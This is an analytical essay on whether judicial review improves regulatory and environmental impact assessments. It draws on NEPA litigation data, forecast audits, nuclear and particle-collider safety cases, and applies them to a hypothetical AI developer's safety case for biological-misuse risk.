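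The likely reason is that judges look hardest at an analysis when the agency relies on it. An agency with a good analysis therefore benefits from explaining how it used it, while an agency with a very poor one may be safer not explaining this. Carrigan and colleagues found that an explanation clearly increased the risk of losing only when the analysis scored five or less. That is very low for an executive agency, but the SEC's rules scored about that before 2012.

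An agency that leaves a factor out of its reasoning can still lose in court. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that a rule on power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year, but it said the estimate had played no role in its decision. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency for ignoring costs.

A company that writes a safety case has to argue from evidence, so it can leave less out. Norwell could not plausibly tell a judge that its trial with novices had nothing to do with the decision to release Tern. But it could run five tests, base its argument on the two most favorable and never mention the others. To prevent this, a law could require the company to list every relevant test and explain how each one affected its decision.

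It is doubtful that the 3.7-point figure applies to Norwell. If it did, raising the quality of its risk assessment by three points would cut the chance of a remand by about 11 percentage points. Because a remand would cost $20 million, the improvement would be worth about $2.2 million to Norwell, more than four times the cost of rerunning the trial. A written explanation would still be the cheaper choice if it satisfied judges almost as well.

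Good management alone could explain the correlation that Carrigan and colleagues found, because a well-run agency may hire both better economists and better lawyers. The study also counts unchallenged rules as having survived, so it doesn't separate avoiding a lawsuit from winning one. Ellig interviewed 25 senior federal officials, and most said that the quality of the analysis had little effect on whether anyone sued, which depended more on how costly and controversial the rule was. They generally thought that good analysis helped once a case reached court.

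Skeptics can point to another of the study's results. Courts were less likely to overturn a rule if the agency had published a longer preamble, the explanation that accompanies a proposed rule, even after allowing for the quality of the RIA. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that longer preambles may justify the rule more thoroughly, but a cautious agency lawyer might simply conclude that writing more helps a rule survive review.

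### The grades for environmental impact statements

For decades, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) graded other agencies' draft impact statements. It gave one grade for the project's effect on the environment and another for the information in the draft, which it could call adequate, insufficient or inadequate. In *Looking at the quality of draft environmental impact statements over time*, Tzoumis and Finegold (2000) found that the grades declined between 1970 and 1997. A follow-up, *Comparing the quality of draft environmental impact statements by agencies* (2007), found that from 1998 to 2004 agencies' performance was still weak and drafts still often lacked information.

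Later grades were no more encouraging. According to the *2017 Annual NEPA Report* (Nicholson, 2018), EPA graded the information in 52 drafts in 2017 and judged only six adequate. It found insufficient information in the other 46 but rated none inadequate.

After more than four decades of NEPA lawsuits, agencies were still writing incomplete drafts. The drafts might have been worse without the lawsuits, but there is no comparison group to test this, because every federal agency had faced NEPA lawsuits since the early 1970s. EPA also graded drafts, whereas judges review final statements, so its grades don't reflect any missing information that an agency added after reading EPA's comments.

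The mix of projects in the sample also changed. By 1997, agencies were writing about 500 draft and final impact statements a year, down from 2,000 earlier, according to the Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned Quarterly Report* (1997). They had switched to environmental assessments for many projects, often by promising to reduce the harm. The projects that still needed a full statement were probably more difficult on average, so grades could have fallen even if agencies worked just as carefully.

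The grades for 2017 have a similar problem. If EPA had no objection to a project, it didn't grade the information in the draft. The share of drafts left ungraded for this reason rose from 35% in 2016 to 58% in 2017, so the graded drafts came from a smaller and more troubled group of projects.

Supporters of court review could even cite the decline in grades as evidence that strict review had kept quality up. Between 1976 and 1989, the Supreme Court repeatedly told judges to defer to agencies under NEPA, so grades may have fallen because review weakened. But they could also have fallen because EPA's staff became stricter, and the published trend is consistent with both explanations.

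The grades also cannot show whether expert reviewers do better than courts. The Dutch commission too finds fault with most of the assessments it sees, but it uses different criteria and reviews different kinds of projects. A fair comparison would need the same people to score American and European assessments of similar projects.

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) compared how often agencies were sued over their impact statements with how long the statements took, rather than with their grades. Agencies that spent longer tended to face fewer lawsuits, but with so few agencies to compare, the pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The Forest Service took about a year less than average and attracted more than its share of lawsuits, while the Federal Highway Administration took over seven years and attracted far less than its share. The Fish and Wildlife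 Service was an exception, taking roughly the average time but exceeding its share by even more than the Forest Service did.

Time is also a poor measure of quality, since a statement can sit untouched for two years. Logging may attract lawsuits however long the Forest Service spends on its analysis. Even a strong link between time spent and lawsuits would mainly suggest that careful work prevents lawsuits, and wouldn't show that the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies work more carefully.

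### A possible test since 2025

The recent retreat from court review could provide better evidence because it is the reverse of what happened to the SEC. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County*, the D.C. Circuit declared in a pipeline case that "the era of searching NEPA review is over" (American College of Environmental Lawyers, 2025). If fear of judges had been keeping quality up, impact statements that agencies began after *Seven County* should be worse than earlier ones.

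EPA can't supply the scores for this test. It stopped grading draft environmental impact statements in October 2018, according to *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* by NRDC, an environmental group. Other agencies had complained that grades varied between EPA's regional offices. NRDC objected that the public would now have to read long technical comments to find out how good a statement was.

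Independent experts could instead score statements from before and after the ruling without knowing the dates. They could use environmental reviews under state laws, which the ruling did not directly change, as a comparison group. If the statements got worse because agencies dropped side issues but kept their main analysis intact, that would lend some support to the skeptics' view about defensive paperwork. If agencies also stopped running useful studies, supporters could argue that agencies had done those studies because they feared judges.

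The researchers would still have to separate the ruling's effects from those of other changes. Agencies rewrote their NEPA procedures the same summer and had fewer permitting staff, and the page limits were only two years old. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026) describes another difficulty in research on what permitting laws cost. Some developers change a project or never propose it because they expect trouble, and even a careful comparison of finished projects will miss those decisions. A study of assessment quality would miss them too, including cases where the threat of a lawsuit led an agency to choose a safer project before anyone had written an assessment to score.

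## What reviews change in forecasts and decisions, and what lawsuits cost

Experts who score an assessment can judge its reasoning, but they can't tell whether its forecasts will come true or whether anyone will act on them. If the forecasts are wrong, or officials ignore them, better reasoning may only have made the document more expensive. Someone has to go back to the project years later to check both.

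### Checking the forecasts

*Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) reviewed published checks of impact forecasts against actual outcomes and found that the practice was not widespread. In one of the most detailed American attempts, a research team in the 1980s identified every forecast in 29 final impact statements from the previous decade, 1,105 in all. Fewer than a quarter gave a number, almost two-thirds were purely verbal, and only one gave a numerical probability for the effect.

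The team then tried to establish what had happened in 239 cases, using monitoring data, agency files and 120 interviews.

| How the forecast compared with events | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| So vague that the result fell within its range | 64 | 27% |
| Obvious, not yet testable, or no effect predicted and none found | 21 | 9% |
| Somewhat inaccurate, disputed or unclear | 65 | 27% |
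| Clearly wrong, or missed or badly understated a harm | 20 | 8% |

The forecasting record looks good or poor depending on how one counts vague forecasts. A 1977 statement about a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, said the schools had room for the new pupils. Enrollment at the local school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have been correct whether the development brought no children or hundreds.

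Clear errors were rarer. A statement for a new suburb in Virginia ruled out any possibility that bullets would overshoot a nearby firing range. In April 1983, military police practicing at the range hit several houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets.

Forecasts about controversial effects were the least accurate, averaging 2.3 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.8 overall. Opponents are most likely to sue over such effects, so the prospect of a lawsuit evidently didn't make these forecasts reliable. But the effects people argue about most may also be the hardest to predict. In one case, the Environmental Protection Agency predicted an effect in its comments, the Army Corps of Engineers flatly denied it, and the effect occurred. A judge checks whether an agency responded to a comment, and a denial with a plausible reason would usually pass.

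Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, found a similar pattern in Britain. They examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and could check 488 (56%). They could not check the rest, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effect depended on timing. Of the predictions they checked, 79% were accurate or nearly accurate. Only six effects had gone unpredicted. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, likewise reports that assessors rarely miss an effect but often get its size wrong. Getting the size wrong would be a serious weakness in Norwell's safety case, which claims that the risk from Tern is below a particular limit.

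Some forecasting errors also run mostly in one direction. In *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, Maest, Kuipers and colleagues reviewed impact statements for 70 large American mines and compared predicted with actual water quality at 24 of them. According to a summary of the research by the campaign group Earthworks, *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines*, problems were worse than predicted at the vast majority of mines, and nobody had adjusted the models to account for past failures. The 24 mines may not be typical of the 137 major mines that Maest and Kuipers identified as subject to NEPA in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*. Still, random error alone would have made water quality better than predicted about as often as worse.

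Forecasts of benefits can also be too optimistic. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found that the economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia came later and were smaller than promised. Near Boston, the Army Corps justified a deeper shipping channel by predicting that deeper-draft tankers would use it. The number of deep-draft ships fell instead because their main customer, a power station, closed.

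Without knowing any biology, a court could send back a safety case that contained only vague claims. "Novices gain little from Tern" is as hard to disprove as the forecast about the schools. Someone could check a claim such as "Fewer than one novice in 20 will complete the laboratory plan after a week of practice" six months after release. But fear of a lawsuit might also encourage false confidence. EIANZ finds that assessment reports tend to avoid expressing uncertainty, possibly in part because their writers want to appear confident and avoid challenge.

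### What happens to the projects

Ortolano and Shepard (1995) describe a textbook account in which assessors predict the effects of each alternative and the agency uses those predictions to choose one. Critics object that this account ignores politics and misrepresents how officials decide. Evidence on this point from the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe was mixed. Ruple and Race note that the American studies of environmental results cover a narrow range of projects in a limited area.

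Large transport projects provide clearer examples of change, though much of it came from bargaining. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, describe how the planners of Boston's "Big Dig" highway project tried to avoid environmental lawsuits by signing more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or offset the project's effects. These agreements accounted for half the project's total cost.

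Environmental and community groups sued over the Century Freeway in Los Angeles soon after NEPA became law. A court halted work in 1972, after the state had cleared a third of the route. The two sides settled in 1979, and the road was finished in 1993. Its cost had risen from $500 million to about $2.2 billion, and the settlement required the state to build housing at an expected cost of $300 million.

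Some of these agreements presumably protected people from noise, pollution or the loss of their homes. But Bennon and Wilson cite research showing that groups also used the threat of delay to pursue aims unrelated to a project's harms. A group that threatened to sue Norwell might settle for stricter content filters, which could make Tern safer, or for free access to the model for local schools, which would not reduce the risk of a biological attack.

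Other changes aren't recorded in any agreement. Federal agencies completed 1,776 impact statements in 1976, 577 in 1984 and between 120 and 167 a year from 2010 to 2018, according to Bennon and Wilson. They think agencies pursued fewer projects with large effects and tried to structure others to fall below the threshold for a full statement. Ruple and Race suggest a more favorable explanation for the recent decline among agencies that manage federal land. In their view, these agencies have become better at reducing harm and so can use a shorter review. The totals don't show whether an agency made a project safer, split it into pieces or dropped it.

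A lawsuit can also produce more analysis too late to be useful. The Forest Service's Smokey Project was a plan to reduce fire risk on about 7,000 acres of California forest, partly by thinning trees. An environmental group sued in 2013 over the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In 2017, a judge ruled that the agency hadn't taken a hard look or considered a reasonable range of alternatives, and halted the project. The Forest Service supplied more information, the judge lifted the order in 2018, and an appeals court sided with the agency in 2019. The largest fire in California's history burned the whole site before work could begin in earnest.

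This account comes from *The Procedural Hangover* by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to speed up energy and forest projects. The institute argues that NEPA lawsuits often harm the environment they are meant to protect, and it chose the Smokey Project to make that point. It concedes that nobody can know how much the thinning would have changed a fire that covered more than a million acres.

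### How often opponents sue

Researchers disagree about whether NEPA lawsuits are rare or common, largely because they measure them against different totals. Ruple and Race counted 1,499 lawsuits filed from 2001 through 2013, or about 115 a year. They compared that yearly figure with an estimated 51,000 NEPA decisions a year and concluded that opponents challenge about one decision in 450. Bennon and Wilson looked only at 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and found that 100 of them faced lawsuits before construction.

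Adelman and Glicksman also consider NEPA lawsuits rare in *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*. But their estimate for full impact statements, which Bennon and Wilson quote, is much closer to the high figure than the low one.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA lawsuits | All NEPA decisions (estimated) | 0.2% |
| Ruple and Race | Court rulings on whether a statement was adequate | Final impact statements | 16% |
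| Adelman and Glicksman | Challenges to impact statements | Impact statements | 20% |
| Bennon and Wilson | Projects sued before construction, under any law | Large energy and transport projects with an impact statement | 28% |

Most of the 51,000 decisions concern routine actions that are exempt from detailed study, and hardly anyone sues over those. The total is a rough figure that Ruple and Race extrapolated from the number of impact statements. They also mention an estimate of about 145,000 reviews a year, which would lower the lawsuit rate to about one in 1,250. Counting more routine exemptions lowers the overall rate but doesn't change the risk to a large project.

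The 16% and 28% figures differ because they count different things. The 16% figure leaves out lawsuits that ended without a ruling on the statement, including settlements. The 28% figure includes suits under other laws and covers only energy and transport projects. Counting only the projects that faced a NEPA claim lowers it to 25%.

Suppose Norwell makes 1,000 small product updates and releases two frontier models in a year, and a group sues over one of the models. The group has challenged about 0.1% of Norwell's decisions and half of its frontier releases. A legislator estimating how busy the courts would be might use the first figure, but an investor in Norwell's next model would care about the second.

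Lawsuits challenged 64% of the solar farms in the sample of large projects, the highest share among the major sectors. The sample included only 22 solar farms, all of which needed an impact statement because of federal land, funding or approval, so the figure is weak evidence about solar power in general. Lawsuits were also common for wind farms (38%) and power lines (31%), compared with 26% for new highways.

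Solar projects spent an average of 2.4 years in review, while new highways spent 9.6. Bennon and Wilson suspect that this is partly because a private developer loses money while it waits. It may therefore finish the study quickly and accept the risk of a lawsuit, while a public agency may keep revising to protect itself. Energy and transport projects differ in many other ways, but if this explanation is right, it complicates the skeptics' prediction about defensive paperwork. As a private company in a hurry, Norwell might publish a thin safety case and risk a lawsuit.

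### Time in court

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal. Because agencies usually won, the institute concludes that NEPA litigation "overwhelmingly functions as a form of delay." The institute's later study of more than 1,400 trial and appeals court cases found a median of 19 months in court, with 7% of projects spending over six years. Ruple and Race cite a similar median of 23 months.

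The 4.2-year average is longer mainly because it covers only disputes that reached an appeals court and counts from when the review came out, before anyone had sued. None of these figures measures delay directly, because an agency can often go ahead during a lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop. Government surveys cited by Bennon and Wilson recorded an average of 32 injunctions a year, compared with 115 lawsuits. But a lawsuit alone may make lenders hesitate, and a privately financed project can become unprofitable if costs rise in the meantime.

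In the larger Breakthrough Institute study, courts found a legal flaw in 26% of rulings and required the agency to revise or redo its analysis. The institute treats this as evidence that judges usually defer to agencies. A supporter of court review could reply that one faulty review in every four rulings is a lot, and that the figure leaves out cases that settled. It also leaves out the improvements agencies made to their reviews because they expected a lawsuit, which are the benefit supporters care about most.

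### Page limits and deadlines

In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements. Most were shorter than 15 pages, and only six were longer than 85. Between 2013 and 2018, the average final statement had 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices, according to figures in Bennon and Wilson.

Agencies wrote these long statements even though the Council on Environmental Quality had set a limit of 150 pages in 1978, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. A senior official could approve a higher limit, and judging by the averages, agencies seem to have had little trouble exceeding the 1978 limits.

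Preparation was also slow. Ruple and Race report that statements completed between 2010 and 2017 took a median of 3.6 years from the announcement of the study to the final decision, and a quarter took more than six years. They note that NEPA isn't responsible for all of this time, because funding can run out and applicants can change their plans.

In 2023, Congress wrote nearly identical page limits and a two-year deadline into NEPA itself. The page limits seem to have had some effect, since the Clean Air Task Force found that environmental impact statements for energy projects became modestly shorter. But the limits don't apply to appendices, so an agency can move defensive material there instead of cutting it.

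It is too early to say whether the deadline has worked. A study that began in mid-2023 was not due until mid-2025, and a list of finished statements omits those still overdue. Agencies also rewrote their procedures in 2025, so even a clear improvement could have another cause. Ruple and Race warned in 2020 that strict limits could produce weaker analysis and therefore more lawsuits. Analysis may still get weaker, but agencies now have less reason to fear losing in court because judges have become more deferential since *Seven County*.

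### Courts and the pace of AI releases

A highway takes years to build, so a court has time to intervene before most of the harm occurs. A company can release an AI model to millions of people in a day, and leading developers released new frontier models every few months in 2026. The table shows how many newer models Norwell would release during each process if it released one every five months.

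| Process | Time | Newer models released |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review by the Dutch commission (target) | 6 weeks | 0 |
| Court ruling within the SPEED Act's proposed deadline | 180 days | 1 |
| Typical NEPA lawsuit | 23 months | 4 |
| Impact statement under the 2023 deadline | 2 years | 4 |
| Typical impact statement, 2010–2017 | 3.6 years | 8 |
| Review and lawsuit, through appeal | 4.2 years | 10 |

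The full NEPA process is far too slow for Norwell. The fastest impact statements in the data took a year, and only 36 of 1,161 were that fast. Environmental assessments, the closer equivalent of a safety case, are sometimes much quicker. Ruple and Race report averages of one month at the Bureau of Indian Affairs and four months at the Office of Surface Mining, but 18 months at the Forest Service.

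The usual remedies would also come late. By the time a judge was ready to send Tern's safety case back for more work, Norwell might have stopped selling Tern, and the judge might dismiss the lawsuit because there was nothing left to fix. Vacatur would cancel the release of a model that few people still used. If Norwell had published Tern's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no court order could retrieve all the copies.

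Late remedies weaken the deterrent as well. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a $20 million remand could justify spending $500,000 to rerun the trial. But most of that $20 million was lost sales. If the ruling comes after Tern's sales have ended, a remand might cost only $1 million in extra work. The expected loss is then $100,000, less than the cost of rerunning the trial, so Norwell has no financial reason to rerun it, even if a written excuse would never satisfy the judge.

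A preliminary injunction could stop a release within days or weeks, while the lawsuit continued. The plaintiff would have to convince the judge that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, probably before anyone had examined all of Norwell's files. Many groups would also learn of a release only when it happened, unless the law required the company to publish its safety case beforehand.

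A legislature could allow more time for review by requiring a waiting period. Norwell might have to publish the safety case 60 days before release. Opponents would have two weeks to sue, and a judge would have the remaining time to rule on obvious gaps. In that time, a judge could probably discover that the company had tested the wrong version of the model. But 60 days is a large part of a five-month cycle, and a rival in a country without the rule could release its own model in the meantime. The delay would be easier to justify if it applied only to models with a substantial increase in dangerous capabilities.

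Slow lawsuits would work better against practices that continue from one model to the next. Agencies already use "tiering," in which a broad impact statement covers the common issues and later reviews refer to it. Norwell could similarly write one document explaining how it tests for biological risks and a shorter one for each model. A ruling against the common document after 23 months would come too late for Tern but could change how the company tested its next model. A settlement could also bind the company for years, as the Century Freeway settlement did, although that one led to a decade of often bitter hearings.

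Fines would still penalize a company after its model had left the market. Courts generally can't award money damages for a poor NEPA review, so a legislature would have to create this remedy. If the fine for an inadequate safety case depended on the revenue Tern had earned, Norwell could not escape it by replacing Tern before the judge ruled. A fine would not help the victims of an attack in the meantime, but it would give the company a reason to run the better trial before release.

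## Whether courts can judge assessments of rare catastrophes

Fines come too late for the worst harms, and an assessment of such a harm often rests on a single tiny probability that nobody can test by waiting to see whether the harm occurs. The arithmetic suggests that judges shouldn't readily accept a figure such as one in a billion, even though they normally defer to experts on scientific predictions.

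### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk on the condition that the calculation is right. The full risk has a second part:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

In symbols, with X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

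Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we allow only a one in a thousand chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, we still think a catastrophe is unlikely, and put the chance at one in a thousand. The first part of the formula comes to just under one in a billion, and the second to one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

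If the experts refine their calculation and get one in a trillion, the total risk barely changes. If checking the argument cuts the chance of a flaw to one in 10,000, the total risk falls to about one in ten million. So when the claimed risk is this small, examining how people made the assessment helps more than refining the calculation. This matters less for ordinary risks, where allowing for a possible flaw might change an estimate from 10% to 10.001%.

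Norwell's numbers are less extreme, but the formula still changes whether it meets its limit. The company puts the added risk of a biological attack at one in five million per year, well below its limit of one in a million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be one in 100,000. The total is about 1.2 in a million, which exceeds the limit. About 85% of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If outside checks cut the chance of a flaw to 5%, the total would fall to about 0.7 in a million and Norwell would pass with the same trial results.

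Ord and colleagues collect error rates from other fields to gauge how often assessments are flawed. Journals retract only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but under one statistical model the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these figures comes from safety assessments, and many of the mistakes were probably harmless, but the figures make a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw look optimistic.

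An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Norwell's theory might be that most would-be attackers lack laboratory skills. Its model is the trial, in which a novice with one day stands in for an attacker. Its calculations turn the trial's results into a yearly risk. If Norwell were 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations, the chance of a flaw in at least one of them would be about 7% (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99).

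Some of the worst mistakes are in assumptions that seemed too obvious to check. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) describes the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo. The physicists left lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, out of their model because they thought it would not react. It did, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted five. Fallout killed a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat outside the area the US Navy had closed off. A later test was also about three times as powerful as predicted, because of the same assumption.

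If someone claims a risk of one in a billion, the possibility of a hidden flaw pushes the estimate up, because nearly every other possible value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, for estimates in general, a hidden flaw might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than claimed.

Protection against unknown flaws is possible even though every argument might have one, because a second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, that would bring the total back down to about two in a billion. This requires the arguments to be independent, which they aren't if both teams learned the same mistaken theory or used the same data.

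The weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, since Ord and colleagues concede that we are unlikely ever to have an accurate value for it. They think a rough guess is still enough to show that the official number is too low, and that seems right, but a judge may need more than a rough guess to decide what to do about it.

### Spent fuel and aging reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has had to defend its NEPA assessments of unlikely accidents in court several times. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in the most recent case, *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Garcia, 2026), recounts two earlier ones.

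The first, *New York v. NRC* (2012), concerned the deep pools of water in which nuclear plants keep used fuel. The Commission had to assess the harm from leaks during additional years of storage. It relied on the limited damage from past leaks and on its program for monitoring the pools and enforcing the rules. The court rejected both arguments because past leaks were weak evidence about the extra years, and "merely pointing to the compliance program" could not support a scientific finding about the future.

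The judges could reach this conclusion without knowing how concrete degrades, because the Commission had answered about a different period from the one it was asked about. Norwell would make the same mistake if it argued that Tern is safe because nobody has misused its earlier, weaker models and because it bans customers who break its rules.

The Commission then wrote a new assessment, analyzing how leaks could start and spread, what would determine the damage, and what would happen if a leak went unnoticed for a long time. States sued again, objecting that the Commission still relied on monitoring to detect leaks. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit accepted the new assessment because monitoring was now only one part of the argument.

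The new assessment was better, at least in that it addressed the right question, but it is less clear that the decision changed. The Commission still relied on monitoring, and by the end of 2024, 85 of the country's 94 operating reactors had renewed their licenses at least once, though some may have done so before the 2012 ruling.

The 2026 case was about accidents that badly damage a reactor's core. When a plant applies to run for up to 20 more years, the Commission relies on a general impact statement that covers issues common to all plants. In the 2024 version, the Commission called the environmental impact of severe accidents "small." Such accidents could do great harm, but the Commission considered them so unlikely that the harm multiplied by the probability was low. The environmental groups Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club objected that the Commission had not properly considered how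 reactor parts wear out or how climate change affects storms and floods.

The Commission's main defense was its margin of error. In 1996, it had deliberately overestimated the risk and still called it small. Its newer estimates, which covered earthquakes and other outside events that the 1996 analysis had not quantified, were on average about 120 times lower. The Commission estimated that other factors might raise the risk four- or fivefold. The groups neither disputed the margin nor estimated how much aging or storms might reduce it. On July 21, 2026, the court ruled for the Commission.

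On aging, the Commission's answer was similar to the one that had failed in 2012. It assumed that parts would keep failing at a constant rate, largely because its safety programs were meant to ensure that. Garcia acknowledged that the Commission "relied heavily" on these programs, but he distinguished the earlier case because this time they supported a forward-looking study of accidents instead of replacing one. That difference is real, but a lawyer could also read the rulings as advice never to offer a compliance program as the whole answer and to include a large margin alongside it.

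The ruling also repeats the Commission's description of the 120-fold reduction as a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent." Nothing can decrease by more than 100%, and a 120-fold reduction is a decrease of about 99%. The error is harmless because it doesn't change the margin, but neither the Commission nor the three judges corrected it, even though the case depended on that margin.

A 120-fold margin protects well against the kind of omission the groups complained about, but less well against a basic mistake in the method, because that mistake could have produced the margin itself. Decades of reactor operation put some limit on how wrong the method can be, but a company with a new AI model has a much shorter record. Norwell's best estimate is also only a fifth of its limit, and its own range of plausible values extends to 50 times that estimate, or ten times the limit, so it couldn't honestly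 use the Commission's defense.

As in 2016, the analysis had improved but the conclusion hadn't changed. The Commission called the risk small in 1996 and again in 2024, with better data. That may simply be because the risk is small. We can't learn from these cases how often a better assessment would expose a danger that a worse one had missed.

### The collider cases

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator near Geneva that CERN, the European physics laboratory, started up in 2008. Critics feared that it could create a tiny black hole that would grow and eventually swallow the Earth.

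Opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider sued in several courts. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty protects CERN from lawsuits there. The European Court of Human Rights refused to intervene, in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho sued the US government under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). They argued that the government should have written an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the collider.

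According to Tan, an editor at the law journal MTTLR, the government replied that Sancho had no injury of his own, because the LHC could harm him only by destroying the whole world. It also argued that the suit came about a decade too late and that CERN was responsible for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported. She found the American role too small to bring the project under NEPA. An appeals court dismissed the suit in August 2010, according to Daily Maverick (2010). Winning would probably have achieved little, because NEPA could only have required a pause while the government wrote an impact statement.

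*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) shows that none of these courts examined the safety argument, which had changed repeatedly.

| Year | Reason for thinking colliders safe | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future will have enough energy to make a black hole | In 2001, theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions |
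| 2003 | Any black hole will evaporate almost at once | In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it, and CERN stopped relying on it |
| 2008 | Black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain stars | One astrophysicist disputed this, and the authors answered some of his points |

The physicists reached the same conclusion each time, and Johnson suggests that their research was results-driven. CERN's John Ellis told a reporter in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion." His reason was that natural cosmic rays already answered each new worry. The physicists could also have kept reaching the same conclusion because they were right. The LHC has since run at close to its full design energy without destroying the Earth. This rules out a high risk of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show whether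 the risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

Physicists made serious mistakes about safety at an earlier collider. Around 1999, a panel of four assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, which critics feared might turn the planet into a small, very dense ball. Under one set of assumptions, the panel put the upper limit on the risk at one in 5,000 and said that this left "a comfortable margin of error." (*Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (Johnson 2022) gives the limit as one in 10,000.) A second team, from CERN, declared it safe to run the collider for 500 million years.

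Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found conceptual errors in both papers. The CERN team's numbers showed only that the Earth would probably not be destroyed early in those 500 million years. The panel recalculated its limit as one in 50,000 and withdrew its judgment about how much risk was acceptable. An outsider's criticism improved the assessment without any help from a court, but it did not change the laboratory's decision to run the collider.

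Whether one in 5,000 is "comfortable" is a value judgment, not a question about physics. The panel's members wanted the results of the experiments, and most other people would gain little from them. A judge could have noticed that the panel had presented its value judgment as a technical finding.

### Judging the assessors instead of the physics

Courts have some power to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. Johnson describes a 1940s dispute between a Kentucky railroad and a coal company that was removing the underground pillars holding up a mountainside. The experts who testified were evenly split on whether this endangered the trains. The trial judge refused to stop the mining, partly because a deadly landslide would take an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed him in 1946, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

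Judges don't always take that approach. In 1997, a court used official estimates of costs and probabilities when it refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying almost 33 kilograms of plutonium. If the formula is right, the court should have asked how reliable those estimates were.

Johnson, a law professor, proposes that they find out by examining the people who made the assessment and how they reasoned. The 2009 version of the proposal has four factors, and the later one adds fraud. Applied to the LHC, they look like this:

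- Theory. New or disputed theory deserves less trust. The safety argument for colliders had changed twice in nine years.
- Quality of the work. A judge should count the layers of assumption and ask where the data came from. The 2008 argument depended partly on observations of eight stars, and for five of them it cited only a single paper.
- Credulity and neglect. The culture of an organization may discourage doubt. CERN's chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero, not very small.
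- Independence. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its own theory division. One of them co-wrote the main safety paper with a physicist who was about to take up a visiting post at CERN.
- Fraud. Johnson found no sign of it in the LHC's safety work.

Judges already know how to ask most of these questions, because lawyers routinely challenge witnesses over bias and inconsistency. Courts can also order an organization to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath, which no outside scientist can do. Johnson imagines a drug company declaring its product safe because five of its employees said so, and thinks this would cause a scandal.

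Another of Johnson's tests is to compare what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall was sure that the LHC was safe. But when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that even unlikely events deserve attention if they would do enough damage. Randall acknowledged the tension and said she didn't quite know how to resolve it.

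Johnson wants a test that either side can win. Critics would always lose if judges trusted scientists completely, and nobody could do a new experiment if any doubt were enough to stop it. Johnson's preliminary view was unfavorable to CERN, but he wanted a judge to hear the evidence first and did not say that a court should have stopped the LHC.

### Objections to the proposal

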